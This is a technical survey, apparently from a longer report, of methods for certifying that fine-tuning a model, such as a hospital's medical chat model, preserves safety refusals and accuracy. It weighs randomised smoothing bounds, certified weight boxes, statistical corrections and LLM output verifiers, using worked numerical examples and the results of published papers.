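Chen, Wei and colleagues tested how common such tolerance is. For Qwen2.5-7B, they state with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of random directions leave its AdvBench safety score unchanged when σ is 0.01. When σ is 0.02, the figure drops to 65 percent. The noise was large enough to change the wording of the models' refusals, but they still refused. Larger models tolerated more noise, and the basin of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights was nearly twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B.

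When the researchers searched for the most damaging direction, safety, maths, coding and general knowledge had already collapsed at the smallest step they tried, in all the models they tested. This is compatible with the models surviving random noise, because random noise spreads its length over billions of directions. With σ = 0.01 and 7 billion weights, the total length of the noise is about 0.01 × √7,000,000,000, or nearly 840, but it typically moves the model by only about 0.01 along any one direction chosen in advance. Surviving random noise of length 840 is therefore almost no evidence that a model would survive a move of even length 1 in the most damaging direction.

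Real fine-tuning lies between these extremes. Chen, Wei and colleagues conjecture that benign fine-tuning should do no more harm than random noise, since its purpose is to improve the model. By "benign" they mean training on data similar to the original training data, a narrower sense than usual. Along the direction of ordinary Alpaca training, the safe region was narrower and had sharper edges. It was also narrower for the insecure code from the emergent misalignment experiments than for secure code, although the model retained general knowledge equally well in both directions. The hospital's consultations are probably more like Alpaca than like Qwen's original data, so the conjecture wouldn't cover them.

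### The distances that the bound covers

With σ = 0.01 and a starting score of 99 percent, the guarantee falls to 91 percent when the weights move 0.01, 63 percent at 0.02 and 25 percent at 0.03. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured how far models with about seven billion weights move in practice.

| Change to the model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Training on harmful AdvBench examples, step size 0.000001 | 0.071 |
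| Training on Alpaca, step size 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Training on Alpaca, step size 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| From the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version | 25.98 |
| From the chat version to another official version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152.06 |
| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of it | 358.99 |

Every distance in the table is too long for the bound to apply, because the paper gives the radius of its guaranteed region as 0.01. The gentler Alpaca run moved the weights 25 times that far, and the other moved them more than 300 times that far.

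Even a radius of 0.01 looks optimistic. In that calculation σ is 0.003, and the paper's main example has a smoothed score of at least 0.9. With these numbers, the paper's theorem guarantees a score of only 0.02 at a distance of 0.01, and the guarantee drops below 0.5 at about 0.004. A starting score very close to 1 would give a stronger guarantee, but the paper doesn't explain which score it used to set the radius.

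The noise levels in the paper are also hard to reconcile. The main example uses σ = 0.003, but an appendix gives 0.03 for the same section. The model still wrote fluent refusals at 0.01, but in another set of results its coding score had fallen to zero by 0.006. Some of these figures probably use different scales. Even at 0.03, the most generous value, a score of 0.99 would fall to about 0.48 at the distance measured for the AdvBench run (0.071), and to zero at the distance for either Alpaca run.

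Chen, Wei and colleagues describe common fine-tuning as staying inside the basin, whose radius they put at 251, but outside the guaranteed region. This is true of most of the table, though DeepSeek's version of the maths model, at 359, is outside both. Being inside the basin doesn't show that an update is safe. The shortest update in the table used harmful examples, and safety collapsed quickly along its direction, while a much longer one, to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, kept the model safe. If the hospital used the basin's radius as its limit, it would approve an update that destroyed its model's refusals.

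Some everyday operations also exceed the certified distance. Developers often release weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds a weight of about 0.02 to the nearest 0.00012 or so. If most of the 7 billion weights were about this size, rounding them would move the model a distance of roughly 3. This rounding does no noticeable harm in practice, but the bound couldn't show that it was safe.

More noise would extend the guarantee, but too much makes the model's output unusable. Keeping 91 percent of harmful requests covered at a distance of 3.14, starting from 99 percent, would require a σ of 3.14. That is more than 150 times the size of a typical weight (0.02), and no model would produce sensible text with that much noise added.

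Developers can train a model to tolerate more noise, as Chen, Wei and colleagues did with a 127-million-weight version of GPT-2. When they later fine-tuned it on Alpaca, its loss on general web text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with a rise from 2.94 to 3.49 after ordinary pretraining. This is a useful reduction in forgetting, but the experiment didn't test refusals, and the improvement is far below the factor of hundreds that the guarantee would need. The researchers argue that as models grow, basins widen and fine-tuning needs to move the weights less, so very large models might one day learn new tasks within the guaranteed distance. They acknowledge that current models don't yet do this.

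A better proof based on the same information won't close the gap either, because the imaginary cliff reaches the bound exactly. Certifying a longer distance requires more information about the network than the smoothed score, such as the layer-by-layer calculations used in interval certificates.

### The model that the hospital would deploy

Even within the certified distance, the theorem covers only the average over the cloud of noisy models. The hospital would normally deploy the model at the centre of the cloud, without noise. Because a single point has no effect on the average, that model could answer every harmful request even if the noisy models around it refused nearly all of them. This is unlikely for a model that the hospital has tested, but the evidence for that would come from the tests rather than the theorem.

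Chen, Wei and colleagues also consider adding noise once and deploying the resulting model. In their experiments, one noisy model usually behaved much like the average. Their theorem for this case guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

score of one noisy model ≥ smoothed score − L × σ × √(2 ln(1/δ))

L is the steepest slope of the original, unsmoothed score, and its value is unknown. Adding noise removed L from the bound, but applying the bound to a single model brings it back.

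The hospital could make the guarantee apply by adding fresh noise to the fine-tuned weights for every request. The smoothed score would then be the model's actual average refusal rate on the requests used in the calculation. But the hospital would have to draw billions of random numbers for each patient's message and accept any harm the noise does to medical answers. It would also have to keep its fine-tuning within a few hundredths of the original weights, which would probably be too little for the model to learn anything useful from the consultations.

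## Certifying a region of weights in advance

A single limit on how far the weights can move applies equally in every direction, so it has to be small enough for the most dangerous one. A certificate can allow larger changes if it follows the network's calculations and gives each weight its own limits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute such limits before anyone proposes an update. Any later fine-tuning that stays within them keeps the required behaviour, whatever data or training method it uses. So far they have done this for small image classifiers and single layers on top of language models, but not for a whole chat model.

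### From a safe procedure to a safe region

Written out, their definition of a safe update uses a score φ, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let θ be the current weights, D′ any dataset, and M(θ, D′) the change that training on D′ makes to the weights. The updating procedure M is safe with limit δ if

average of φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y) ≤ δ for every dataset D′

The average is over the whole population of inputs x and correct outputs y for the original task. "Every dataset" includes datasets that someone designed to do damage.

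Nobody can go through all possible datasets, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues turn this into a requirement on the weights. They look for a connected region T around θ in which every weight setting θ′ meets the limit:

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

They call T a locally invariant domain. It is a certified region, and a procedure that always ends inside it is safe by definition.

A region containing only θ would leave no room to learn, so the goal is to certify the largest region possible. If one region contains another, the larger region's best model for the new task is at least as good as the smaller region's. When neither contains the other, size is a less reliable guide, because the extra room may lie in directions that don't help with the new task.

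Finding the largest region of any shape would take far too much computation, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a box, which gives each weight a lowest and a highest permitted value. (Their framework also allows slanted shapes called zonotopes, but the method they work out in detail uses boxes.) A box for a model with eight billion weights is a large file of 16 billion numbers, but a computer can quickly check whether a fine-tuned model is inside the box.

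### A box around two weights

Take a model that multiplies two inputs by the weights 2 and −1 and adds the results. For the input (1, 1) its score is 1, and the specification says that this score must stay positive. If each weight may move by up to r, the lowest possible score is

(2 − r) + (−1 − r) = 1 − 2r

This is positive as long as r is less than 0.5. If the developer leaves a margin and chooses r = 0.4, the first weight may lie between 1.6 and 2.4 and the second between −1.4 and −0.6. No model in this box scores below 0.2.

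Now suppose fine-tuning would set the weights to 1.2 and −0.5. Their score is 0.7, so they are harmless. But both weights are outside the box, so the procedure moves each one to its nearest limit, giving 1.6 and −0.6. This step, called projection, undoes part of the training here without preventing any harm, because the certificate covers only a square piece of a much larger safe area.

The shape of a box can matter as much as its size. The proposal would have fit in a box with different sides. For this input, the score drops only when a weight falls, so both weights may rise freely. If the first may fall by up to 0.85 and the second by up to 0.1, the score can't drop below 0.05. A real specification usually limits rises too, because it covers many inputs, some with negative values.

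Projection works with any training method because the guarantee depends only on the final weights. In their image experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which keeps the weights inside the box throughout training, so the other weights can compensate for those that have reached a limit.

The arrangement could also let the hospital fine-tune on confidential consultations without either side showing its data to the other. The model's developer, which has the private safety tests, could calculate the box and publish only the limits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that such guarantees could support terms of use for people who adapt a published model. The limits wouldn't stop anyone who chose to ignore them.

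### Carrying intervals through a network

The lowest score was easy to find in the example because each weight appeared once. For a network with several layers, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which applies interval arithmetic one layer at a time. Other researchers had mostly used it for small changes to a network's input, but here the input is a known test example and the weights are uncertain.

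The first layer's weights each have a lowest and a highest value, so each unit in that layer has a lowest and a highest output. These intervals become the inputs to the next layer, where the method has to multiply one interval by another. If a weight is a ± r and its input is b ± s, the method uses

a × b ± (|a| × s + r × |b| + r × s)

For a weight of 2 ± 0.4 and an input of 1 ± 0.1, this gives 2 ± 0.64, or 1.36 to 2.64. The true range is 1.44 to 2.64, so the result is slightly too wide but contains every possible value. The formula also works for whole matrices, and a complete pass takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

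Between layers, a network applies an activation function to each unit's output. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. If the function never falls as its input rises, the method applies it to both ends of the interval.

At the last layer, the method compares the lowest score for the correct label with the highest score for every other label. If the correct label's score is still higher, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of test examples that pass is a lower bound on the test accuracy of every model in the box. This bound is often pessimistic, because different examples may fail at different weight settings, so there may be no single model that fails on all of them.

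Intervals also don't track how numbers depend on each other, as in the toy network that added x to −x. Suppose a hidden unit h multiplies an input of 1 by the weight 2 ± 0.4. Then h lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and the method can only bound h − h within ±0.8, even though it is always 0. The same problem arises in real networks, which rarely subtract a number from itself but constantly combine quantities that partly cancel.

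The errors then build up from layer to layer. For example, a network might have layers of 400 units, where every weight is about 0.05 in size and may move by 0.001, and every input is about 1. Ignoring the activation functions, the uncertainty in each unit is ±0.4 after the first layer, about ±8.6 after the second and about ±175 after the third. In the actual network, positive and negative changes would largely cancel, but the interval method calculates its bounds as if they all added up.

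Uncertainty in an early layer goes through the most multiplications, so the box has to be narrowest for the early weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues name this as their main limitation. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider, and in a deep enough network the early layers may be practically frozen while most of the room for change is in the last layers. Their method accepts a network of any size, but the box it returns may be too small to be useful.

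More careful arithmetic can recover some of what plain intervals lose. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) represents uncertain quantities in terms of shared unknowns. If h = 2 + 0.4a, with a between −1 and 1, then a cancels in h − h and leaves exactly zero. In a test on a handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of weights, every weight in the first layer could move by 0.03 percent of the range between that layer's smallest and largest weights. ModelStar verified 189 of 200 images, and an earlier method verified 52. The earlier method used linear bounds instead of plain intervals, so the comparison doesn't show how much Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues would gain by switching.

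ModelStar is most precise when only one layer changes. If two layers change, the unknowns from one multiply those from the other, and the method has to put boxes around the products. It also uses boxes to save memory in large layers. In a second digit classifier, it could verify all 20 test images when the second layer's weights changed by 0.2 percent, but the third layer's weights could change by only about 0.05 percent. Zubair and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to using boxes to save memory. ModelStar also only checks a range of weights that someone has chosen, whereas the hospital needs a method that finds one.

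### Telling apart networks with identical outputs

The two-weight networks with the weights 1 and 1 and the weights 10 and 0.1 always give the same output, but they have different certified regions. Suppose the output for an input of 1 must stay within 0.5 of its original value of 1. If both weights may move by the same amount r, the highest outputs are

(1 + r)² for the balanced network

(10 + r)(0.1 + r) for the lopsided one

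The first stays below 1.5 for r up to about 0.22, and the second only for r up to just under 0.05. The certificate therefore uses information about the weights that no test of the outputs could reveal, which Bakman and colleagues say certification must do.

Projection limits the training step that made the lopsided network's output jump to 11.01. That step proposed the weights 10.01 and 1.1. Projecting them onto a box of ±0.049 leaves the first weight alone and moves the second back to 0.149, so the output is about 1.49. The balanced network's step to 1.1 and 1.1 is inside its own box, so projection doesn't change it and the output is 1.21.

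If the sides of the box may differ in length, the lopsided network can have a box of about ±2.2 for the large weight and ±0.022 for the small one. This box has the same area as the balanced network's square, so a developer would have to compare the limits on each weight, not just the areas, to see the difference between the networks.

### Searching for a large box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a large box by maximising

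size of the box + λ × (δ − worst-case score)

where the worst-case score is the interval bound on the average of φ, and λ works like a price for breaking the limit. The search alternates between two moves. It raises λ when the worst-case score is above δ and lowers it when there is slack. Then it adjusts the sides of the box to increase the total.

In the example with weights 2 and −1, suppose the score must stay at or above 0.2. At first λ is zero and nothing discourages widening, so the box grows past ±0.4. The lowest score falls below 0.2, the price rises, and eventually narrowing the box improves the total. The box then hovers around ±0.4, and may be slightly too wide when the search stops. (The published formulas for the two moves have their signs reversed, probably because the software minimises instead of maximising. Anyone who copied them literally would shrink the box.)

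The search also needs a score that changes smoothly. Accuracy doesn't, because each prediction is either right or wrong, so the search uses "soft accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the correct label. After the search, a final check calculates the worst-case value of the real specification across the box. Only this check has to be sound, because a poor search may return a smaller box than necessary or one that fails, but it can't make an unsafe box pass.

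Longer searches found larger boxes that were less useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early. The search seemed to gain volume by widening the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, while keeping the weights that mattered most almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save a series of boxes, check each one, and let later training use whichever is closest to the proposed weights or gives the lowest loss on the new task.

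### InterContiNet, the forerunner

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) had already put a certified box around a network's weights in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, to limit forgetting in networks that learn one task after another. Their method, InterContiNet, first trains the centre of the box like an ordinary network. It then freezes the centre and shrinks the intervals around it, starting from the widest allowed, until enough training examples are guaranteed to keep their correct labels. Training on the next task must keep the weights inside this box, and it produces a smaller box of its own.

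The user chooses how much accuracy to protect. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, one network reached 95.3 percent on its first task. With a setting of 95 percent, later training was guaranteed not to lower its accuracy on the training data below 0.95 × 95.3, or about 90.5 percent. A setting of 5 percent guaranteed almost nothing, yet first-task accuracy stayed above 90 percent. The guarantee covers every model in the box, and the worst of these can be far less accurate than the one training finds.

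Wołczyk and colleagues split two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), into five pairs of classes each and trained a network on one pair after another. In the easiest version of the test, the network is told which pair an image comes from. In the second, it uses the same two labels for every pair, such as "even" and "odd". In the hardest, it must choose among all ten classes. The table gives average accuracy in percent after the last pair. Neither EWC, which penalises changes to weights that seem important for earlier tasks, nor LwF, which trains the network to keep its earlier outputs on new images, comes with a guarantee.

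| Images and version | InterContiNet | EWC | LwF | Training on everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair known | 98.9 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| MNIST, same two labels | 77.8 | 76.9 | 82.8 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, ten classes | 40.7 | 18.9 | 49.4 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pair known | 72.6 | 67.3 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, same two labels | 69.5 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 19.1 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 82.7 |

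InterContiNet performed about as well as EWC, so the guarantee sacrificed little performance compared with that kind of defence. But for CIFAR-10 the researchers protected only a tenth of each task's accuracy, which guarantees at most 10 percent accuracy, while guessing between two classes would give 50 percent.

The method's inventors acknowledge other weaknesses. They calculate the guarantee on the training examples, so it may not hold for new ones. The method can't handle batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's outputs using running averages, because nobody knows those averages in advance. A long series of tasks could also shrink the box to nothing, although in a run with 20 tasks the network could still learn at the end.

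Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add that InterContiNet stops at a valid box instead of looking for the largest one, and that its shrinking step is unstable. The step size for the intervals ranged from 1,000 in one experiment to 10⁻²⁰ in another. They credit InterContiNet as the closest earlier work, and one of its stages already in effect computes a certified region.

### From test examples to the whole population

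Interval bounds show how a box of models behaves on particular test examples. The definition of a safe update is about the average over the whole population, so the certificate also needs a statistical step. For a score between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. To guarantee a limit δ with confidence 1 − β from N examples, the worst-case average on those examples must be at most

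δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the correction for sampling error is √(2.996/2,000), or about 0.039. Certifying 90 percent accuracy across the box of weights therefore requires a worst-case accuracy of at least 93.9 percent on those examples. If the score has no upper limit, it is either capped or handled with an approximation that isn't strictly a proof.

One sample of examples can bound the average scores of all the infinitely many models in a box. For each example, the interval bound on φ is at least as high as the score of any model in the box. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the population average of these bounds, which therefore also limits the average score of every model in the box. The hospital could even fine-tune on the certifying examples afterwards and keep the guarantee, as long as the model stays inside the box.

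This argument requires the box to be fixed before anyone draws the certifying sample, because a search that uses the sample can fit the box to those particular examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the examples should be held out during training, but their published algorithm uses the same dataset for training and then for the box search, and they don't describe a fresh sample for the final check. As written, the procedure therefore doesn't satisfy the assumption behind its confidence level. The error may be small when there are many examples, but nobody has bounded it.

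A developer with 2,000 examples could solve this simply by using 1,000 for the search, then fixing the box before using the other 1,000 to certify it. Saving several boxes requires a larger correction, because later training chooses among them. A search of 700 steps that saves a box every 20 steps produces 35 boxes, and replacing β with β/35 raises the correction from 0.039 to about 0.057.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires more requests than necessary when failures are rare. If the hospital wants at most 1 percent harmful answers, it can't get a certificate from 1,000 requests, even if the worst-case bound shows no failures, because the correction of 0.039 is already above 0.01. It would need about 15,000. Since each request either passes or fails, the hospital could instead use the exact binomial calculation, which requires only about 300 requests if none fail.

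### Experiments with image classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with random pairs of one odd and one even digit. Their network had two small convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and one final layer. The box covered the weights in all three layers. After each pair, they computed a new box and kept only its overlap with the earlier ones. If one task allows a weight from 1.6 to 2.4 and another allows 1.9 to 2.8, the weight must stay between 1.9 and 2.4.

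Over 100 runs, the new method did about as well as EWC and LwF in the harder versions, while guaranteeing a minimum accuracy for any later training that stays inside the box. InterContiNet's limits often became too tight for the model to learn much. In a separate timing test with two tasks, the new method took 43 seconds, InterContiNet 70 and ordinary training 16. Computing the box took 13 of the 43 seconds, compared with 52 of the 70 for InterContiNet. A developer who publishes a box for many users would only need to compute it once.

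A network's weights after one task can also be far from those it needs for the next. After learning two digits, it may confidently give one of those two labels to any image, and the weights that would let it output a third label may lie outside the box. The researchers reduced this problem by penalising confident answers to random noise during the first task.

Keeping old examples helped more. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues stored 1,000, 5,000 or 15,000 of them, and recomputed the box around the newest weights when the network could not reach a target accuracy. With the largest store, their method beat A-GEM, a standard method that also reuses old data, in the ten-class version. However, each new box used only 200 stored examples per task. The Hoeffding correction for a sample of that size is about 0.087, and drawing repeatedly from the same store further weakens the assumption of fresh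 data.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used ResNet18, a larger pretrained network. All of it was trained on the first task, but only the final classifier was changed and certified afterwards. The published details are inconsistent. The main text describes that classifier as one linear layer and mentions five random tasks, while an appendix describes a small network and lists four hand-picked pairs of an animal and a vehicle. When every pair used the same two labels, the method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives. Its guaranteed minimum was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved, as expected, because the minimum has to cover the worst model in the box. All the methods did badly when they had to choose among all the classes.

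### Text classifiers on frozen embeddings

The experiments closest to the hospital's question use language models but leave them unchanged. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took five models that turn text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They trained one linear layer on top of each to label comments from the Jigsaw dataset as hateful or not. Then they computed boxes for this layer that would preserve its balanced accuracy on Jigsaw, which is the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless comments.

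Next they retrained the layer inside the boxes on five other hate-speech datasets, including one about emoji. Staying inside the boxes sometimes lowered accuracy slightly on the new data. In other cases, accuracy matched or beat that of a baseline that used one of the five models without a certified box. The guaranteed minimum accuracy on Jigsaw was well above a trivial level in many cases, and the actual accuracy after retraining was higher.

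A second experiment started with a classifier that labelled English text as negative, neutral or positive, and retrained it on other languages from a set covering eight. For three of the embedding models, accuracy was similar to that of a baseline trained with EWC and occasionally better, again with a useful guaranteed minimum accuracy on English. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call these results the first evidence that such guarantees are possible in practical systems built on language models.

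A linear layer on frozen embeddings is the easiest case for intervals, because its inputs are known exactly and each weight affects only one label's score. Zubair and colleagues prove that a box describes the possible outputs of such a layer exactly. The errors that build up over many layers cannot occur here, so good results are weak evidence about boxes that include a language model's own weights.

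Balanced accuracy also needs a larger statistical correction. If only 100 of 1,000 comments are hateful, accuracy on hateful comments is estimated from just those 100. Bounding the accuracy on each group separately and averaging the two bounds gives a correction of about 0.09 instead of 0.039.

A hospital could still use this result if it screened incoming messages with a small classifier on top of a frozen embedding model and wanted to adapt that classifier to medical language. A box could guarantee that the adapted classifier still catches a stated share of the dangerous messages it caught before. The guarantee would cover only the classifier, and the chat model behind it could still stop refusing harmful requests.

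### Shaping the box for the next task

A box is more useful if the developer knows which tasks the model will later be fine-tuned on. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this with a small amount of data from the next task, which they call a lookahead buffer. They estimated which weights that task would need, froze the others, and searched only for wider limits on the weights that mattered. Without the buffer, they could only freeze the weights that the current task needed most.

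The table shows the accuracy on a second pair of digits in the ten-class version, averaged over 15 runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. One column uses the Fisher matrix to estimate which weights matter. The other uses synaptic intelligence, which tracks how much each weight contributed to lowering the loss during training.

| How the search chose its box | Synaptic intelligence | Fisher matrix |
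|---|---|---|
| No weights frozen | 20% | 20% |
| No preview, 5% frozen | 39 ± 24% | 39 ± 25% |
| Preview, 50% frozen | 37 ± 22% | 35 ± 18% |
| Preview, 82.5% frozen | 73 ± 18% | 73 ± 15% |
| Preview, 95% frozen | 7 ± 14% | 5 ± 12% |

The preview raised accuracy from 20 to 73 percent, but only with the right share of weights frozen. With 95 percent frozen, too few weights were left to learn the task. The results also varied a lot between runs, and the researchers found the best share by trying seven shares on the same problem. In the text experiments, the preview did at least as well as an ordinary search, and with synaptic intelligence it noticeably improved both the guarantee and the accuracy on the new task.

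The preview doesn't weaken the certificate, because it affects only which box the search proposes. The final check still uses data from the original task. If next year's task needs weights outside the box, the projection will keep the weights inside it, and the model will learn less but stay within the certified limit.

A developer who wanted to leave room for hospitals to fine-tune the model would therefore need text that resembles their consultations. Public medical conversations might work, or a hospital could supply a few hundred anonymised ones. If the text were a poor match, the hospital's model would keep its refusals but learn little about the hospital's patients.

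## Extending certificates to models that write text

The hospital wants a certified region for a whole chat model with eight billion weights, but harm in free text has no agreed formula, patients can send an unlimited variety of requests, and the bounds loosen with every layer and every generated token. Several partial methods avoid one or another of these problems, usually by proving something narrower than the hospital wants.

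### Harm without a formula

A certificate for an image classifier needs only the correct label of each test image. For a chat model, someone has to decide whether a sentence about how long insulin stays in the blood is harmful, and that can depend on who is asking. The usual solution is to let a judge decide. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) accept any judge that reads only the answer and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. The judge can be anything from a list of forbidden strings to another language model. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen judge.

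The judge's mistakes then become part of the specification. Suppose the hospital proved that a judge flags at most 1 percent of the answers from any model in a region. If the judge misses a quarter of harmful answers, up to about 1.3 percent of answers could be harmful. But that limit holds only if the judge misses no more than a quarter of the harmful answers from every model in the region. People can measure a judge's mistakes only on models they have run, and the region contains infinitely many others.

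*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts such judges with a checker whose error rate has a proven limit. To check whether two large matrices of zeros and ones multiply to a third, the checker multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and compares the results. A wrong product passes two independent checks at most a quarter of the time, whatever the matrices. A language model judge has no such limit, and may confidently approve wrong answers to one kind of question even if its average accuracy is good.

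### Unlimited requests

Verifiers of image classifiers often cover every picture within a small distance of a given one. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) points out that text has no useful equivalent. Changing "safe dose" to "fatal dose" replaces one word but reverses the meaning of the request. Checking every request is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁵ sequences of 50 tokens.

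A certificate therefore has to rely on a sample of requests. Like a test, it then limits only the model's average behaviour across requests and doesn't cover attackers who adapt theirs. Fine-tuning could make the model answer every request about untraceable insulin and still keep it inside its certified region, if such requests were rare enough.

The hospital could reduce this problem by certifying each topic separately. To be 95 percent confident that a 1 percent limit holds for every one of 44 topics, it would need about 675 requests per topic, or nearly 30,000 in total, even if the worst-case calculation found no failures. That is a lot of work, but possible. Insulin would still get its own limit only if somebody thought to list it as a topic.

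### Long answers

Interval bounds already loosen as they pass through a network's layers, and a chat model may have dozens of them. Generating text loosens the bounds further, because the uncertainty multiplies with each token. Suppose a proof showed that no update in a region can raise the probability of any next token by more than 5 percent of its current value. The probability of a 200-token answer could still rise by a factor of up to 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A harmful answer that originally had a one-in-a-million probability could then have a probability of up to 1.7 percent, and the bound on giving any harmful answer is the sum of the bounds for each one.

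Certifying only the opening of an answer would avoid most of this growth. If each of the first five tokens of a refusal kept a probability of at least 99 percent, the model would begin with those five tokens at least 95 percent of the time. Such a proof would be useful because refusals depend heavily on their first words, but it wouldn't cover a model that apologises and then gives the instructions anyway.

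BEAVER uses the actual probabilities of one fixed model instead of intervals. It builds a tree of possible answers and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose that, for the insulin request, it has found refusals with a total probability of 0.85 and harmful answers with a total of 0.03. The remaining 0.12 is unexplored, so the probability of a safe answer lies between 0.85 and 0.97. These bounds are sound even if the hospital stops there, and exploring further would narrow them.

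Wadhwa and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion weights, far larger than those in the work on certified regions. They used 300 prompts for each of three harms: leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. A prompt counted as safe if the model had at least a 90 percent chance of giving an acceptable answer. On toxic text, Qwen3-4B was provably safe on 142 prompts and provably risky on 54, with 104 undecided. Llama-3.3-70B was provably safe on one and provably risky on 279. These prompts included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

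The method is better at proving that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer were 68 and 91 percent, much too wide a range to establish a 1 percent limit on harm. Answers also stopped at 16 or 32 tokens, and longer answers require more computation. The proof covers only the weights the verifier examined, so the hospital would have to repeat it after every update. Repeating it is realistic for short answers, because all 300 prompts for a task took less than 25 minutes on one or two graphics processors.

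### A certified region for a series of choices

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends certified regions to reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy picks one action after another. The method builds on the boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. One of the test problems is Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes in the ice.

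The developer supplies a rule that labels a move unsafe if it could lead straight into a hole. Software uses this rule to list every square with at least one unsafe move, along with the safe moves there. It then searches for a box of weights in which the policy chooses a safe move on every listed square. When the agent trains on a new arrangement of holes, projection keeps the weights inside the box.

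The search needs a smooth score, so it uses the total probability of the safe moves. If a square has two safe moves, a total above two thirds guarantees that the agent picks one of them. At least one safe move then has a probability above one third, while all the unsafe moves together have less than one third, and the agent always picks its most probable move. With M safe moves, the total has to exceed M/(M + 1).

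The table compares two ordinary training methods with SafeAdapt, using averages over repeated runs. EWC penalises changes to important weights.

| Grid and method | Dangerous squares with a safe choice, old layout | Success on the new layout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, unrestricted | 88% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, EWC | 94% | 100% |
| 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, unrestricted | 49% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, EWC | 79% | 100% |
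| 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 88% |

SafeAdapt's 100 percent result on the old layout is proven, without sampling or a confidence level, because the list includes every dangerous square. The drawback appeared only on the largest grid, where the agent sometimes failed to learn the new layout.

The largest policy in these systems had two hidden layers of 256 units and about 73,000 weights, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as the hospital's model. The proof assumes a finite list of situations, at least one safe action in each, an original policy that passes, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. The hospital could meet the last assumption by setting the temperature to zero, but it couldn't list every dangerous situation, since each one would be a request plus everything the model has written so far.

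Labelling actions as unsafe would be just as hard, because a token such as "Take" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the words that follow, whereas a move into a hole is unsafe at once. SafeAdapt also guarantees safety only on the old layout, so a similar proof for the hospital would guarantee that the model keeps its original refusals but would not cover hazards that the new consultations introduce.

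### Reusing an old proof

Another approach doesn't restrict fine-tuning, but checks afterwards whether the old proof still works. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, start from a proof that stores a range of possible values for each layer. After the update, they check whether each new layer still maps every value in one stored range into the next. If the old proof allowed a unit to lie between 0 and 12, and the new layer can only produce values between 0 and 11.4, that step still holds. If every step holds, the proof's conclusion also holds for the updated network.

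Researchers tried reusing a network's proof after fine-tuning on a one-tenth-scale car that steered by camera. Verification tools couldn't handle the whole network, so the researchers kept the convolutional layers fixed and verified only the layers after them. Checking fine-tuned versions took 4 to 38 percent as long as the original proof, counting only the slowest of several checks that could run in parallel. In the worst case, none of the original proof can be reused and the whole network needs a new one.

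Unlike a box computed in advance, this method can approve an update that moved some weights a long way. The check can only be run after training, though, and a failed check doesn't show the hospital how to repair the model. The savings are also hard to predict. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes several later ways to reuse verification work on a changed network and warns that their benefit depends strongly on the problem. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied reuse between different questions about the same image classifier. For some networks, even with only seven layers of 200 units, reuse was very unlikely to make verification any faster.

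*Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reuses computations instead of a finished proof. The researchers certified that small changes to an image don't change the label it gets from ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. This requires running the network on around a thousand noisy copies of each image. By changing only some weights and storing the original network's results, they avoided part of the calculation for each copy.

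| Share of weights updated, whole channels at a time | Verification time saved | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53.4% |
| 8% | 73% | 57.6% |
| 64% | 16% | 60.3% |
| All | none | 61.2% |

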